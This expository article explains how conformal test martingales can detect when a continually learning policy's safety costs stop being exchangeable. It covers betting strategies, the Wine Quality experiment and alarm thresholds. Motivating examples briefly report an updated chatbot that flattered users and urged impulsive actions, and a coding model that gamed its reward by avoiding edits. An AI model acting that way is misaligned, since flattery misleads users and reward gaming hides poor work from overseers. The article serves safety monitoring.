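# Conformal test martingales for detecting when a learning policy breaks exchangeability

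## Safety costs, conformal bounds and why learning undermines them

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past observations to compute a bound on the next one. The user chooses the probability with which the bound holds. The method needs no model of the data's distribution, but it does assume that the past and next observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A conformal test martingale tests this assumption as each new observation arrives.

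The assumption is harder to justify in reinforcement learning, where an agent improves through trial and error, guided by reward. The agent follows a policy, a rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. Most operators train a policy, freeze it and then deploy it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this "train-then-fix" and argue against it wherever a reward signal remains available after deployment. They point to commercial systems that keep learning, such as the policy the ride-hailing company Lyft uses to match drivers to riders. It updates in real time from the outcomes of its matches, and Lyft credits it with over $30 million of extra revenue a year. A learning policy may well earn more than a frozen one, but it also changes the process that generates its safety record, so a bound correctly computed from the old record can stop holding.

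### Episodes and their costs

A policy runs in episodes, such as one drive across town or one attempt at a coding task. When an episode ends, the operator records a single number, the safety cost, that measures how badly the episode violated the safety constraint. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the standard method, which adds up the costs of the individual steps. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) use the worst moment instead. For a car near a pedestrian, they subtract the actual separation from the required separation at each instant and keep the largest result, so a negative cost means that the car stayed farther away than required throughout.

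Safe reinforcement learning usually constrains the average cost. In Bai and colleagues' formulation, a policy is feasible if its expected cumulative cost stays below a threshold. But a policy that incurs zero cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 100 in the next meets an average budget of 1. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can also keep to its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. An operator about to start an episode would rather have a bound for that episode, for instance that its cost will stay below some number with probability 90%.

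### Exchangeability

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent and identically distributed observations are exchangeable, but exchangeable observations need not be independent. Suppose a robot leaves the factory with a wheel defect of unknown size that affects all its episodes alike. To an observer who does not know the size of the defect, the episode costs are dependent, because a high first cost is evidence of a bad wheel and hence of a high second cost. The costs are still exchangeable, because every ordering of them is equally probable, and conformal prediction requires only exchangeability. Exchangeability does rule out trends, since all the observations must have the same distribution and their order must carry no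 information.

The steps within an episode are far from exchangeable. A car that is close to a pedestrian now will still be close a tenth of a second later, and shuffling the steps would produce a physically absurd drive. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) cites this sequential dependence as a reason why standard conformal methods do not carry over to reinforcement learning data. The usual remedy is to treat the whole episode as one observation. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) assumes exchangeability only between trajectories and allows the steps within each one to be correlated. *ENCP* (2026), a method for agents that navigate by verbal instructions, reduces each calibration episode, whatever its length, to its largest step score, so that a bound on this maximum covers every step.

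Treating each episode as one observation reduces the sample size, so 1,000 episodes of 200 steps supply 1,000 observations instead of 200,000. It also assumes that each episode starts afresh. If a battery drains over the day, or each episode begins where the last one ended, the costs of even a frozen policy may not be exchangeable.

### From a rank to a bound

Let $C_1,\dots,C_n$ be the costs of $n$ calibration episodes that the operator collected earlier under a known policy, and let $C_{n+1}$ be the cost of the next episode. Suppose for the moment that no two costs are equal. If all $n+1$ costs are exchangeable, then $C_{n+1}$ is equally likely to have any rank from $1$ (the smallest) to $n+1$ (the largest), whatever the distribution of the costs.

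Now sort the calibration costs as $C_{(1)}<\dots<C_{(n)}$, choose a tolerated failure rate $\alpha$, and set

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,\qquad B=C_{(k)}.$$

The next cost lies below $B$ exactly when fewer than $k$ calibration costs lie below it, which is to say when its rank is at most $k$. Hence

$$\Pr(C_{n+1}\le B)=\frac{k}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha.$$

$B$ is the conformal cost bound. Ties can only raise the probability that it holds. If there are too few calibration episodes, $k$ equals $n+1$ and no calibration cost is large enough to serve as the bound, so $B$ is infinite.

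The probability in this guarantee is averaged over random draws of both the calibration episodes and the new episode, which is why Angelopoulos and colleagues call it marginal. An operator who draws an unusually mild calibration set gets a bound that is too low, and keeps it for as long as that set is in use. With 1,000 independent calibration episodes and $\alpha=0.1$, the effect is modest, since a bound's true failure rate varies around 10% with a standard deviation of just under one percentage point.

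### The conformal p-value

The bound uses the rank of the new cost only to ask whether it is above or below $k$. A test for change can use the whole rank. Number the episodes from the first calibration episode onwards, and let $U_t$ be a fresh random number, uniform between 0 and 1, for each episode $t$. The conformal p-value is

$$P_t=\frac{\#\{i\le t: C_i<C_t\}+U_t\,\#\{i\le t: C_i=C_t\}}{t}.$$

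The first count covers the strictly lower costs. The second covers the costs equal to the new one, including the new one itself, and the random number places the episode within that tied group. If the calibration costs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, the new cost is 1.1 and the random number is 0.3, then $P_5=(3+0.3)/5=0.66$. A high cost gives a value near 1. Vovk (2020), in *Testing randomness*, and Angelopoulos and colleagues count in the other direction, so strange observations get values near 0. Subtracting the value from 1 converts between the conventions.

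In this definition, each episode joins the comparison set once it ends, which is called a growing reference. Under exchangeability, the successive p-values are then independent and uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Uniformity follows from the uniform rank, with $U_t$ filling the gaps between the possible ranks. Independence is more surprising, because the same old costs enter every later comparison. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it using the fact that $P_{t+1}$ depends on the earlier costs but not on their order, while $P_t$ depends on which of the first $t$ costs came last. Given the set of the first $t$ costs and everything that came after them, each cost in the set is still equally likely to have been number $t$, so $P_t$ is uniform whatever the later p-values are.

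The argument fails for a fixed reference, a comparison set that is not updated once monitoring begins. The chance peculiarities of that one calibration set then affect every new episode's p-value, so the p-values are dependent.

So the operator can know exactly how the p-values should behave as long as nothing changes, without knowing anything about the distribution of costs. This is enough to bet against that behavior, and a conformal test martingale uses such bets to accumulate evidence of a change.

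### How an update breaks exchangeability

In a simple example with two episodes, each episode has a cost of 0 or 1, and the policy starts with an even chance of each. If the first cost is 1, the learner corrects the policy and the chance of another 1 falls to 1/4. Otherwise, the policy stays the same. The sequence "1, then 0" has probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and the sequence "0, then 1" has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. These probabilities differ, so the costs are not exchangeable, even though the update made the policy safer.

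Episodes can depend on earlier ones and still be exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues discuss Pólya's urn, where each marble drawn is returned with extra marbles of the same colour. Each draw changes the probabilities of every later draw, yet the sequence of colours is exchangeable. If the urn starts with one black and one white marble and gains one marble after each draw, black-then-white and white-then-black both have probability 1/2 × 1/3. A learning rule could in principle have this symmetry, but there is no reason to expect it of a rule that pushes the policy towards higher reward, since such a rule is meant to make later episodes differ from earlier ones.

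The literature on safe control treats the break in exchangeability as routine. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write that exchangeability fails at every policy update because the next trajectory comes from a different distribution. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that, as a result, a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a further complication, feedback covariate shift, in which the new distribution depends on the data already observed.

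How safety costs change depends on how the operator updates the policy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an abrupt change. On 25 April 2025 the company finished rolling out a version of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, whose training had included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Two days later the problem was clear, and on 28 April the company began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. It had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. A test on safety costs can detect a harm only if someone records a number that rises with it.

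Many small updates produce a drift instead. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor, the code editor company, ships a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours, trained on users' responses to the current one. At one point the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward function did not penalise it for code it didn't write. The editing rate would have dropped steeply if the team had not caught the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function. Cursor also evaluates each version before release, but a check that only compares each version with the previous one can pass them all even as small declines add up to a large one.

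The Composer case also shows that exchangeability can break without the bound failing. If the safety cost had measured the damage done by bad edits, costs would have fallen when the model stopped editing. The old upper bound would still have held, by a wider margin, while the p-values clustered near 0.

An updated policy may complete more tasks while the cost of each episode keeps its old distribution, regardless of what happened earlier. The costs are then still exchangeable, the bound is still valid and the p-values are still uniform, even if every parameter of the policy has changed. An alarm would be false in this case, because the hypothesis under test concerns the costs rather than the policy. The distribution of costs can also change for reasons other than a policy update.

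### Policy or environment

Costs can also rise because the world has changed. Behdin and colleagues distinguish changes caused by the agent's actions from changes in the environment's dynamics that the agent cannot control, such as seasons, ageing hardware or new regulations. They add that goals can change. If an operator tightens the definition of a violation, old and new costs are no longer on the same scale, so the operator has to rescore the calibration episodes before comparing costs.

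The distinction matters in practice because the operator knows different things about the two kinds of change. Prinster and colleagues observe that an agent does not know how the world will respond to an action, but does know exactly how each candidate policy would distribute its actions. If the environment is stationary, past and future differ only in that distribution, and the operator can correct for the difference in advance. The operator has no such knowledge about changes in the environment, such as a wet winter or a worn brake.

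In many deployments the two are linked. When Lyft's policy assigns a driver to a rider, it also moves the driver, which changes the matches available next. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe a tighter feedback loop, in which the bound itself changes the policy. A car's planner might start by cautiously assuming that a pedestrian will stray at most two metres from the predicted path. When data show that the pedestrian strays less, the planner shrinks the margin and drives more assertively. The pedestrian reacts to the new driving, so the data used to set the smaller margin no longer describe the pedestrian's behaviour.

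A p-value computed from costs alone does not distinguish these causes, because a high cost has the same rank whatever produced it. The date of an update provides some evidence, but only weak evidence if updates come every few hours. An operator could keep a frozen copy of the old policy running on a share of the episodes and check whether its costs also rise. This comparison is imperfect when both policies act in the same environment. For example, a new matching policy that strips a district of drivers can also raise the old policy's costs.

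### A running example

A calculated example, not based on measurements from a deployed system, shows the size of the problem. Suppose an operator has 1,000 calibration episodes with independent costs from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As in the pedestrian example, negative costs are episodes with margin to spare. Assuming a normal distribution is less restrictive than it looks, because any increasing transformation of the costs leaves their ranks unchanged. The more important assumption is the size of the later shift.

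For a 90% bound, $k=\lceil 1001\times 0.9\rceil=901$, so the operator uses the 901st smallest calibration cost, which will be about 1.28. While the policy stays the same, about 10% of episodes exceed this bound. Then the policy updates, and the mean cost rises by one standard deviation, from 0 to 1. A new cost now exceeds the bound whenever a standard normal variable exceeds 1.28 − 1 = 0.28, which happens in about 39% of episodes.

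In the first twenty episodes after the update, the operator should expect about eight breaches instead of two. The expected p-value also rises, from 0.5 under exchangeability to 0.76 for the first episode after the update. This shift gives strong evidence of a change over a few dozen episodes but weak evidence over two or three, because an unchanged policy produces a p-value above 0.76 about a quarter of the time.

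If the same rise came in a hundred equal steps, the first step would raise the failure rate from 10% to only 10.2%. The rate would reach 22% halfway through and 39% at the end. The operator would have no single moment of change to look for.

Vovk suggests monitoring exchangeability to decide when to retrain a predictor. With a learning policy, training itself breaks exchangeability, so the operator faces different questions. The first is how many episodes, and how many breaches, occur between a harmful update and the alarm. The second is how much evidence an alarm should require, since a low threshold causes false alarms and a high one causes delay. The third is whether a new bound, computed from recent episodes after an alarm, gives a usable guarantee for the next episode when the policy may already be changing again.

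## Betting against exchangeability: the Wine Quality experiment

If a policy's safety costs stay exchangeable, their conformal p-values are independent and uniform. A tester can bet against this. The bets are fair if the costs are exchangeable, so a large profit is evidence that they are not. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to decide when a prediction model needs retraining, and tries it on the Wine Quality data set. The model in that experiment did not learn during the test, and the scores came from prediction errors instead of safety costs, but the betting works the same way for both.

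### Fair bets and Ville's inequality

The tester starts with a capital of 1. Before each p-value $P_t$ arrives, the tester chooses a betting function $f_t$ that is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. When $P_t$ arrives, the tester multiplies the capital by $f_t(P_t)$. With $f(p)=0.5+p$, for example, a p-value of 0.9 raises the capital by 40% and a p-value of 0.1 cuts it by 40%.

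The tester may choose each betting function in the light of all the earlier p-values. Under exchangeability this foreknowledge is worthless, because the next p-value is uniform whatever the earlier ones were. If $S_t$ is the capital after $t$ bets, then

$$\mathbb{E}[S_t\mid P_1,\dots,P_{t-1}]=S_{t-1}\int_0^1 f_t(u)\,du=S_{t-1}.$$

This process is a conformal test martingale. It is a martingale because its expected next value always equals its present value. The first equality requires the p-values to be independent as well as uniform, so the argument does not apply to a fixed reference, where they are dependent.

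Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how often such a tester gets rich by luck. For any threshold $c>1$,

$$\Pr(S_t\ge c\ \text{for some}\ t)\le \frac1c .$$

To see why, suppose the tester stops playing as soon as the capital reaches $c$. The game is still fair, so the average final capital is at most 1. Every run that reaches $c$ ends with at least $c$, so at most a fraction $1/c$ of runs can reach it. An operator who raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however long the monitoring lasts and however often the operator looks. An operator who instead repeated an ordinary significance test at the 1% level after every episode would sooner or later get a false alarm.

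### The Simple Jumper

Ville's inequality holds for any sequence of fair bets, but a bad sequence will never make money even when the costs have changed. Vovk and colleagues use a simple betting strategy called the Simple Jumper. It has three betting functions,

$$f_\varepsilon(p)=1+\varepsilon(p-0.5),\qquad \varepsilon\in\{-1,0,1\},$$

and a separate account for each. The account with $\varepsilon=1$ gains when p-values are high, which for safety costs means that new episodes are worse than old ones. The account with $\varepsilon=-1$ gains when they are low, and the account with $\varepsilon=0$ never changes through betting. The procedure is as follows.

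1. Put a third of the capital in each account, so that $C_{-1}=C_0=C_1=1/3$ and the total $C$ is 1.
2. Before each bet, take 1% of every account and share the proceeds equally among the three. In symbols, $C_\varepsilon$ becomes $(1-J)C_\varepsilon+(J/3)C$, with the jump rate $J=0.01$.
3. When the p-value arrives, multiply each account by its own betting function.
4. Add up the accounts. The sum is the new capital $S_t$, and the procedure returns to step 2.

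Sharing leaves the total unchanged, and a mixture of fair bets is fair, so the sum is still a martingale. Without sharing, a long run of low p-values would leave almost nothing in the account that gains from high ones. Sharing prevents this by ensuring that each account has at least 1/300 of the total before every bet.

Suppose the first three p-values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The accounts then develop like this:

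| Episode | p-value | Account for low values | Account without bets | Account for high values | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.467 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.141 | 0.333 | 0.605 | 1.079 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.079 | 0.334 | 0.874 | 1.286 |

The first high p-value earns nothing, because the gain in one account exactly cancels the loss in the other. But it shifts money into the account that bets on high values, so the second high p-value brings a profit and the third a larger one.

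No betting function in the set exceeds 1.5, so the capital can grow at most 1.5-fold per episode. Since $1.5^{11}\approx 86$ and $1.5^{12}\approx 130$, capital that starts at 1 cannot reach 100 before the twelfth episode. The true minimum is a little longer because the starting capital is split evenly among the betting functions. If every p-value were 1, the Simple Jumper would pass 100 at the fifteenth episode. So a test of this kind can detect a worsening record, but it cannot replace a rule that halts the policy after a single catastrophic episode.

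The Simple Jumper also raises alarms about improvements, such as the drop in risky edits by Cursor's coding model, because low p-values increase the capital in the account that bets on them. An operator who cares only about harm can leave that account out. The remaining bets are still fair, and Ville's inequality still holds.

### White wines, then red

The Wine Quality data set describes 4,898 white and 1,599 red wines. It lists eleven properties of each wine, such as residual sugar and alcohol, and a quality score from 0 to 10, usually between 4 and 7. The task is to predict the score from the properties. Vovk and colleagues set aside 1,599 randomly chosen white wines as one test stream and used all the red wines as another. This left 3,299 white wines for training.

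They divided these into three folds of 1,100, 1,100 and 1,099 wines. For each fold, they trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the other two folds. They then ran the Simple Jumper over the held-out fold and continued into a test stream. The held-out fold serves as the calibration set because the model has not seen those wines, so its errors on them are comparable with its errors on new white wines. They scored each wine by its actual quality minus its predicted quality and added it to the reference after its turn, so the reference grew.

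When the test stream contained more white wines, the distribution had not changed and the capital drifted downwards. With red wines, all three capital curves turned sharply upwards soon after the first red wine and ended near $10^{70}$. That is an average gain of about 11% per red wine, well below the 50% ceiling, compounded some 1,600 times. The capital would have crossed an alarm threshold of 100 early in the red stream. When Vovk and colleagues repeated the trial with new random splits, this typically happened within the first hundred red wines.

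Running three tests triples the opportunities for a false alarm. If the operator retrains as soon as any of the three capitals reaches 100, the chance of ever retraining needlessly is at most 3%.

The change in this experiment is easy to detect because it is abrupt, complete and permanent, and comes after about 1,100 calibration wines. The result therefore shows that the method works on real prediction errors after a large, sudden shift, but provides little evidence about how well it detects the drift that many small policy updates can produce.

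The choice of score also had a large effect. When Vovk and colleagues replaced the signed error with its absolute value, the capital grew much more slowly, because a model that consistently overrates red wines produces errors with a consistent sign, and the absolute value discards the sign. Scoring each wine by the distance from its properties to those of the nearest training wine made the capital grow faster than any of the prediction errors did. But that score doesn't depend on quality, so it would rise even if the model predicted red wines perfectly. An operator faces the same choice between a test on what the policy encounters, which may react sooner, and a test on safety costs, which reacts only to changes that affect safety.

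The order of the rows in a file can also affect the evidence against exchangeability. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) ran a version of the Simple Jumper with five accounts over the same data, using a nearest-neighbour classifier. With the red wines first and the white wines second, each group shuffled, the final capital was about $10^{39}$. In the file's original order, it was about $10^{56}$. Both orders put the reds first, so the extra evidence came from patterns within each colour. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations in shuffled batches so that irrelevant patterns do not set off alarms. With a learning policy, an operator could reasonably shuffle episodes that ran under the same version of the policy, but shuffling across versions would destroy the signal that the test is meant to detect.

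### Why growth can stop

In one of the three folds, the capital based on absolute errors stopped growing around observation 2,000, roughly 900 red wines after the change. Vovk and colleagues call this "decay" and explain that the red wines had become "a new normal". They saw stronger decay in one fold with support vector regression, another type of prediction model.

This happens because the reference set grows. The first red wine is ranked only against white wines, but the thousandth is ranked against 999 other reds as well. In the running example, the policy stays as dangerous as it was on the first day, but its episodes gradually stop looking unusual. The expected p-value is 0.76 just after the update, 0.63 once 1,000 new episodes have joined the 1,000 calibration episodes, and 0.55 after 4,000 new episodes.

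So a test with a growing reference has a limited time to detect a change. If the change is small, or the capital is low when it happens, the evidence can run out before the capital reaches the threshold. A fixed reference avoids this dilution, but makes the p-values dependent.

### Bets that learn the shape of the p-values

The Simple Jumper's straight-line bets are a crude guess at how p-values will depart from uniformity. If the tester knew the actual density $g$ of the p-values after a change, betting $g$ itself would maximise the expected logarithm of the capital. The tester does not know $g$ but can estimate it from recent p-values and bet the estimate, which is called a plug-in bet. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) includes a version that smooths the past p-values into a continuous curve, known as a kernel density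 estimate.

*A Betting Function for addressing Concept Drift with Conformal Martingales* (Eliades and Papadopoulos, 2021) also uses a histogram. For example, the interval from 0 to 1 could be divided into ten equal bins. If 30 of the last 100 p-values fell into the top bin, three times the expected share, the bet triples the capital when the next p-value falls there too. A plug-in bet can thus increase the capital much faster than 1.5-fold per episode, and it can exploit any shape that persists in the p-value distribution. But it has to learn the shape first, and just after a change, most of the p-values used in the estimate are from before the change, so the bet is nearly flat.

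If a bin is empty, its estimated density is zero, and a single p-value in that bin permanently reduces the capital to zero. To prevent this, Eliades and Papadopoulos reduce the number of bins until none is empty and add a tiny constant to the kernel estimate.

### Losing money while nothing happens

The capital in the white-wine stream fell, even though a fair game keeps the expected capital at 1. This can happen because bets multiply, so a gain of 40% followed by a loss of 40% leaves 84% of the money. Eliades and Papadopoulos prove that, with uniform p-values, any bet drives the capital to zero in the long run. A few extremely lucky runs keep the average up while almost all the others decline.

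A tester who put everything on $\varepsilon=1$ in every episode would typically lose about 4% per episode when nothing has changed. The Simple Jumper loses more slowly, because money gathers in the account that does not bet. Vovk and colleagues simulated a million uniform p-values 100,000 times and found a median final capital of $10^{-1720}$, a loss of about 0.4% per episode, or roughly a factor of 50 per thousand episodes. If a harmful update arrives after a thousand episodes without a change, the tester must first win back that factor of 50.

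In earlier work, Eliades and Papadopoulos tried to keep the tester's capital above a fixed minimum, but they found that this destroyed the guarantee on false alarms, because topping up the capital adds money the tester has not won. Their later proposal, the Cautious betting function, instead limits when the tester bets. It tracks an imaginary player who makes an ordinary plug-in bet in every episode, and the tester joins in only when that player's capital has risen well above its recent low. In their experiments, this meant more than 100 times its lowest value in the last 5,000 observations. Otherwise the tester did not bet, so its capital stayed the same. The decision depends only on earlier p-values, so the game remains fair.

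Eliades and Papadopoulos tested Cautious betting on a simulated classification task in which the correct label depends on whether a number exceeds 0.5. After about 10,000 observations, the cut-off moved to 0.55. In ten simulations, the ordinary histogram bet never detected the change, while the Cautious version detected it seven times. Caution raised the count from three to eight for kernel bets. The detections still took more than 12,000 observations on average, which would be far too slow for most safety purposes. On an easier simulated stream with a change every 10,000 observations, Caution cut the average delay of a 15-bin histogram from about 240 observations to 70.

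Caution can delay the alarm if the harmful update comes early, when an ordinary tester would still have most of the initial capital. With these settings, the imaginary player must multiply its capital by 100 before the tester bets at all, and the tester must then multiply its own capital by 100 to reach a threshold of 100.

Hallberg Szabadváry recommends another protection, which splits the capital equally among five versions of the test with jump rates from 0.0001 to 1. At a jump rate of 1, the accounts are equal before every bet, so gains and losses cancel and that version's capital stays constant. The combined capital therefore never falls below 1/5. This floor is of limited use because the constant fifth never grows, so after a long quiet period the other versions must still recover from their own losses. The mixture's main advantage is that the tester need not know in advance which jump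 rate suits the change.

### Changes in spread

An update can make a policy more erratic without making it worse on average. If the mean cost in the running example stays at 0 but the standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2, about 26% of episodes exceed the bound of 1.28, up from 10%. Unusually good episodes tend to be as common as unusually bad ones, so the p-values cluster near 0 and 1 but still average 0.5. The Simple Jumper's losses at one end cancel its gains at the other, and it has almost no chance of detecting the change.

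Hallberg Szabadváry's Legendre Jumper fills this gap by replacing the straight line with other polynomials. The second-degree version uses

$$f_\varepsilon(p)=1+\varepsilon(6p^2-6p+1).$$

The term in brackets averages zero, so the bet is fair. With $\varepsilon=1/2$, it pays 1.5 at either end of the interval and 0.75 in the middle, so it earns money when costs become more extreme in both directions. With a negative $\varepsilon$, it earns money when costs become more alike. Third-degree bets react to lopsided shapes, and higher degrees to more complicated ones. These are the Legendre polynomials, and the first-degree one gives the Simple Jumper.

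In a simulation with p-values that clustered near 0 and 1 but still averaged 0.5, the first-degree bet lost money while the second-degree bet grew exponentially. (The paper describes these p-values as having a lower variance than uniform ones. Their variance is in fact nearly twice as high, which is why the bet on extremes succeeds.)

A tester who does not know which kind of change to expect can multiply bets of different degrees. On the wine data, with shuffled reds followed by shuffled whites, a product of the first two degrees ended near $10^{52}$, against $10^{39}$ for the first degree alone. But final capital is a poor guide to how quickly a test raises an alarm. In a separate trial modelled on the retraining experiment, Hallberg Szabadváry found that adding the second degree reduced the median delay from 86 red wines to 83 at a threshold of 100, and from 165 to 141 at a threshold of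 a million. First-degree bets already do well there because the change from white to red mainly shifts the errors in one direction. The main reason to add second-degree bets is to detect changes like the doubled standard deviation, which the wine data do not test.

### Why the tester looks only at p-values

All these bets use the history of p-values and ignore the costs behind them. The costs contain more information, but a tester who used the full record could never increase their capital. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proves this for binary data, for any betting game that is fair under every exchangeable distribution and lets bets depend on the raw observations.

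The reason is that exchangeability restricts the next observation so little. Suppose each episode either violates the safety constraint or does not, and the tester wants a bet that pays more than 1 if the next episode is a violation. This bet is not fair, because it would make a profit on average if episodes were independent and violations almost certain, which is consistent with exchangeability. A bet that pays more than 1 on a safe episode is not fair either, because violations could instead be almost impossible. A long record of past episodes may make one of these possibilities very implausible, but a fair bet has to be fair under both.

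The p-values avoid this problem because they have the same known distribution whenever the data are exchangeable, so the tester can always bet against that distribution. Vovk (2023) writes in *The power of forgetting in statistical hypothesis testing* that conformal prediction "works only because of forgetting".

In practice, an operator sees and remembers a policy's crashes and near misses, and may stop the policy because of them. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, work out which guarantees still hold in this situation. The false-alarm bound does, because Ville's inequality covers the entire capital curve at once. If exchangeability holds, the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, and looking at the costs does not change the curve. The operator can therefore watch everything and still rely on a threshold alarm.

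The guarantee on expected capital depends more on how the operator decides when to stop. If the decision uses only the p-values, the expected capital at that moment is at most 1, but if it uses raw costs, the expected capital can be higher. Choe and Ramdas simulated a sequence of independent zeros and ones, with a 30% chance of a one, and bet $1+(p-0.5)$ every time. They stopped at the first run of five zeros. Over 10,000 repetitions the average capital was 1.39, although the chance of a one never changed.

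This matters to an operator who halts a policy after three near misses in a row, with the capital at 20. The operator can still say that the chance of ever reaching 20 without a real change was at most 5%. But that capital no longer counts as the result of a fair game, so the operator cannot average it with the capital from another test and apply the usual threshold. Choe and Ramdas correct for this by shrinking the capital. One of their formulas replaces the highest capital so far, $M$, with $\sqrt M-1$, which turns 100 into 9. The expected value of the result is at most 1 whatever information the operator uses to decide when to stop.

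The Simple Jumper with its equal thirds may need this repair less than other strategies. In Choe and Ramdas's simulations, its average stayed within the limit, whereas the average for a version without the idle account exceeded it. No theorem guarantees that the Simple Jumper's average will stay within the limit.

Ramdas and colleagues show how to use the raw record, at least when each episode has only a few possible outcomes. In effect, the tester plays a separate game against each possible violation rate and counts only the smallest capital among these games. This measure is not a martingale, but its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, including one that depends on raw data. They simulated 5,000 outcomes with a 10% chance of a one, followed by 5,000 with a 40% chance, almost exactly matching the rise in breaches in the running example. The evidence shrank slowly before the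 change and passed $10^{20}$ by the end. However, they designed these bets for sequences in which each outcome depends on the one before. They consider Vovk's conformal approach particularly powerful for abrupt changes.

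## Setting the alarm threshold: three rules on the same data

With a fixed alarm threshold on the tester's capital, detection gets slower the longer the data go without a change, because the capital shrinks during that time. Two rules from statistical quality control, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, avoid this by measuring how much the capital has grown since some earlier time, but they give a weaker guarantee against false alarms.

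### One capital curve, three rules

Let $S_t$ be the capital after $t$ episodes, with $S_0=1$, and let $c$ be the threshold. The fixed-threshold rule raises an alarm as soon as $S_t\ge c$. The other two rules compare the present capital with its past values. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", takes the largest ratio, and Shiryaev–Roberts adds the ratios up:

$$\gamma_t=\max_{0\le i<t}\frac{S_t}{S_i},\qquad \psi_t=\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\frac{S_t}{S_i}.$$

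Each rule raises an alarm when its statistic reaches $c$. Suppose the capital starts at 1 and then goes to 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Dividing the final capital by each earlier value gives the ratios 0.9, 1.125, 1.8 and 1.5. The fixed rule's statistic is the first ratio, 0.9. CUSUM uses the largest, 1.8, and Shiryaev–Roberts uses the sum, about 5.3.

Vovk explains the sum in financial terms. A tester adds one unit of money to the game before every episode and leaves it there. Then $\psi_t$ is the total value of all the units, and $\gamma_t$ is the value of the most valuable unit. A unit added just before a harmful update has lost nothing during the quiet period.

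The operator doesn't have to store the whole curve, because both statistics follow from their previous values:

$$\gamma_t=\frac{S_t}{S_{t-1}}\max(\gamma_{t-1},1),\qquad \psi_t=\frac{S_t}{S_{t-1}}(\psi_{t-1}+1),$$

with both starting at 0. The ratio $S_t/S_{t-1}$ is simply the latest bet's payoff. When Vovk and colleagues computed the sum directly from the capital instead, the result went wrong shortly before the 200,000th observation, because the capital had become too small for the computer to represent.

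### What each threshold guarantees

Under the fixed rule, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most $1/c$. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts guarantee only that the average run length, the expected number of episodes before a false alarm, is at least $c$.

Vovk's proof of the second guarantee uses the pot of money. While the costs stay exchangeable, every unit in the pot is in a fair game, so after $t$ episodes the pot is worth $t$ on average. More precisely, its expected next value is always $\psi_{t-1}+1$, so $\psi_t-t$ is a martingale. If the alarm comes at episode $\tau$, the expected value of the pot at that moment equals the expected number of units paid in, and the pot must be worth at least $c$ for the alarm to happen. Hence

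$$\mathbb{E}[\tau]=\mathbb{E}[\psi_\tau]\ge c.$$

Vovk makes the step rigorous by ending the game by a fixed date, then moving that date later and later. The guarantee also holds for CUSUM because the largest ratio cannot exceed the sum of all the ratios, so with the same threshold CUSUM never raises its first alarm before Shiryaev–Roberts does.

No rule can have both a less than 100% chance of ever raising a false alarm and a finite average run length (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026, *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*). If a false alarm isn't certain, the rule sometimes runs forever, which makes its average run length infinite.

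A rule could raise an alarm at once in half of all runs and still have a long average run length, if the other runs lasted long enough. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore also require the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ episodes to be at most $m/c$. Vovk's argument shows that CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts meet this condition. If the game ends at episode $m$ at the latest, the pot is worth at most $m$ on average, so the chance that it has reached $c$ is at most $m/c$. With a threshold of 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 episodes is at most 10%.

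The waiting times still vary widely. Vovk and colleagues simulated the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure 100,000 times with uniform p-values and a threshold of a million. The average run length was 1.125 million observations, a little above the threshold because the statistic usually jumps past it. But half the runs ended before 781,000 observations, and a quarter before 320,000.

If the operator investigates each false alarm and then restarts the rule, the long-run frequency of false alarms is at most $1/c$. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2020), in *Conformal e-testing*, note that this bound no longer applies after a genuine alarm, when the operator has to reset the whole procedure. They also point out that Shiryaev–Roberts can raise alarms without any evidence of a change. If the tester never bets, every ratio equals 1 and the sum equals $t$, so the rule raises an alarm after every $c$ episodes,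 while CUSUM never raises one.

### Delays on the wine data

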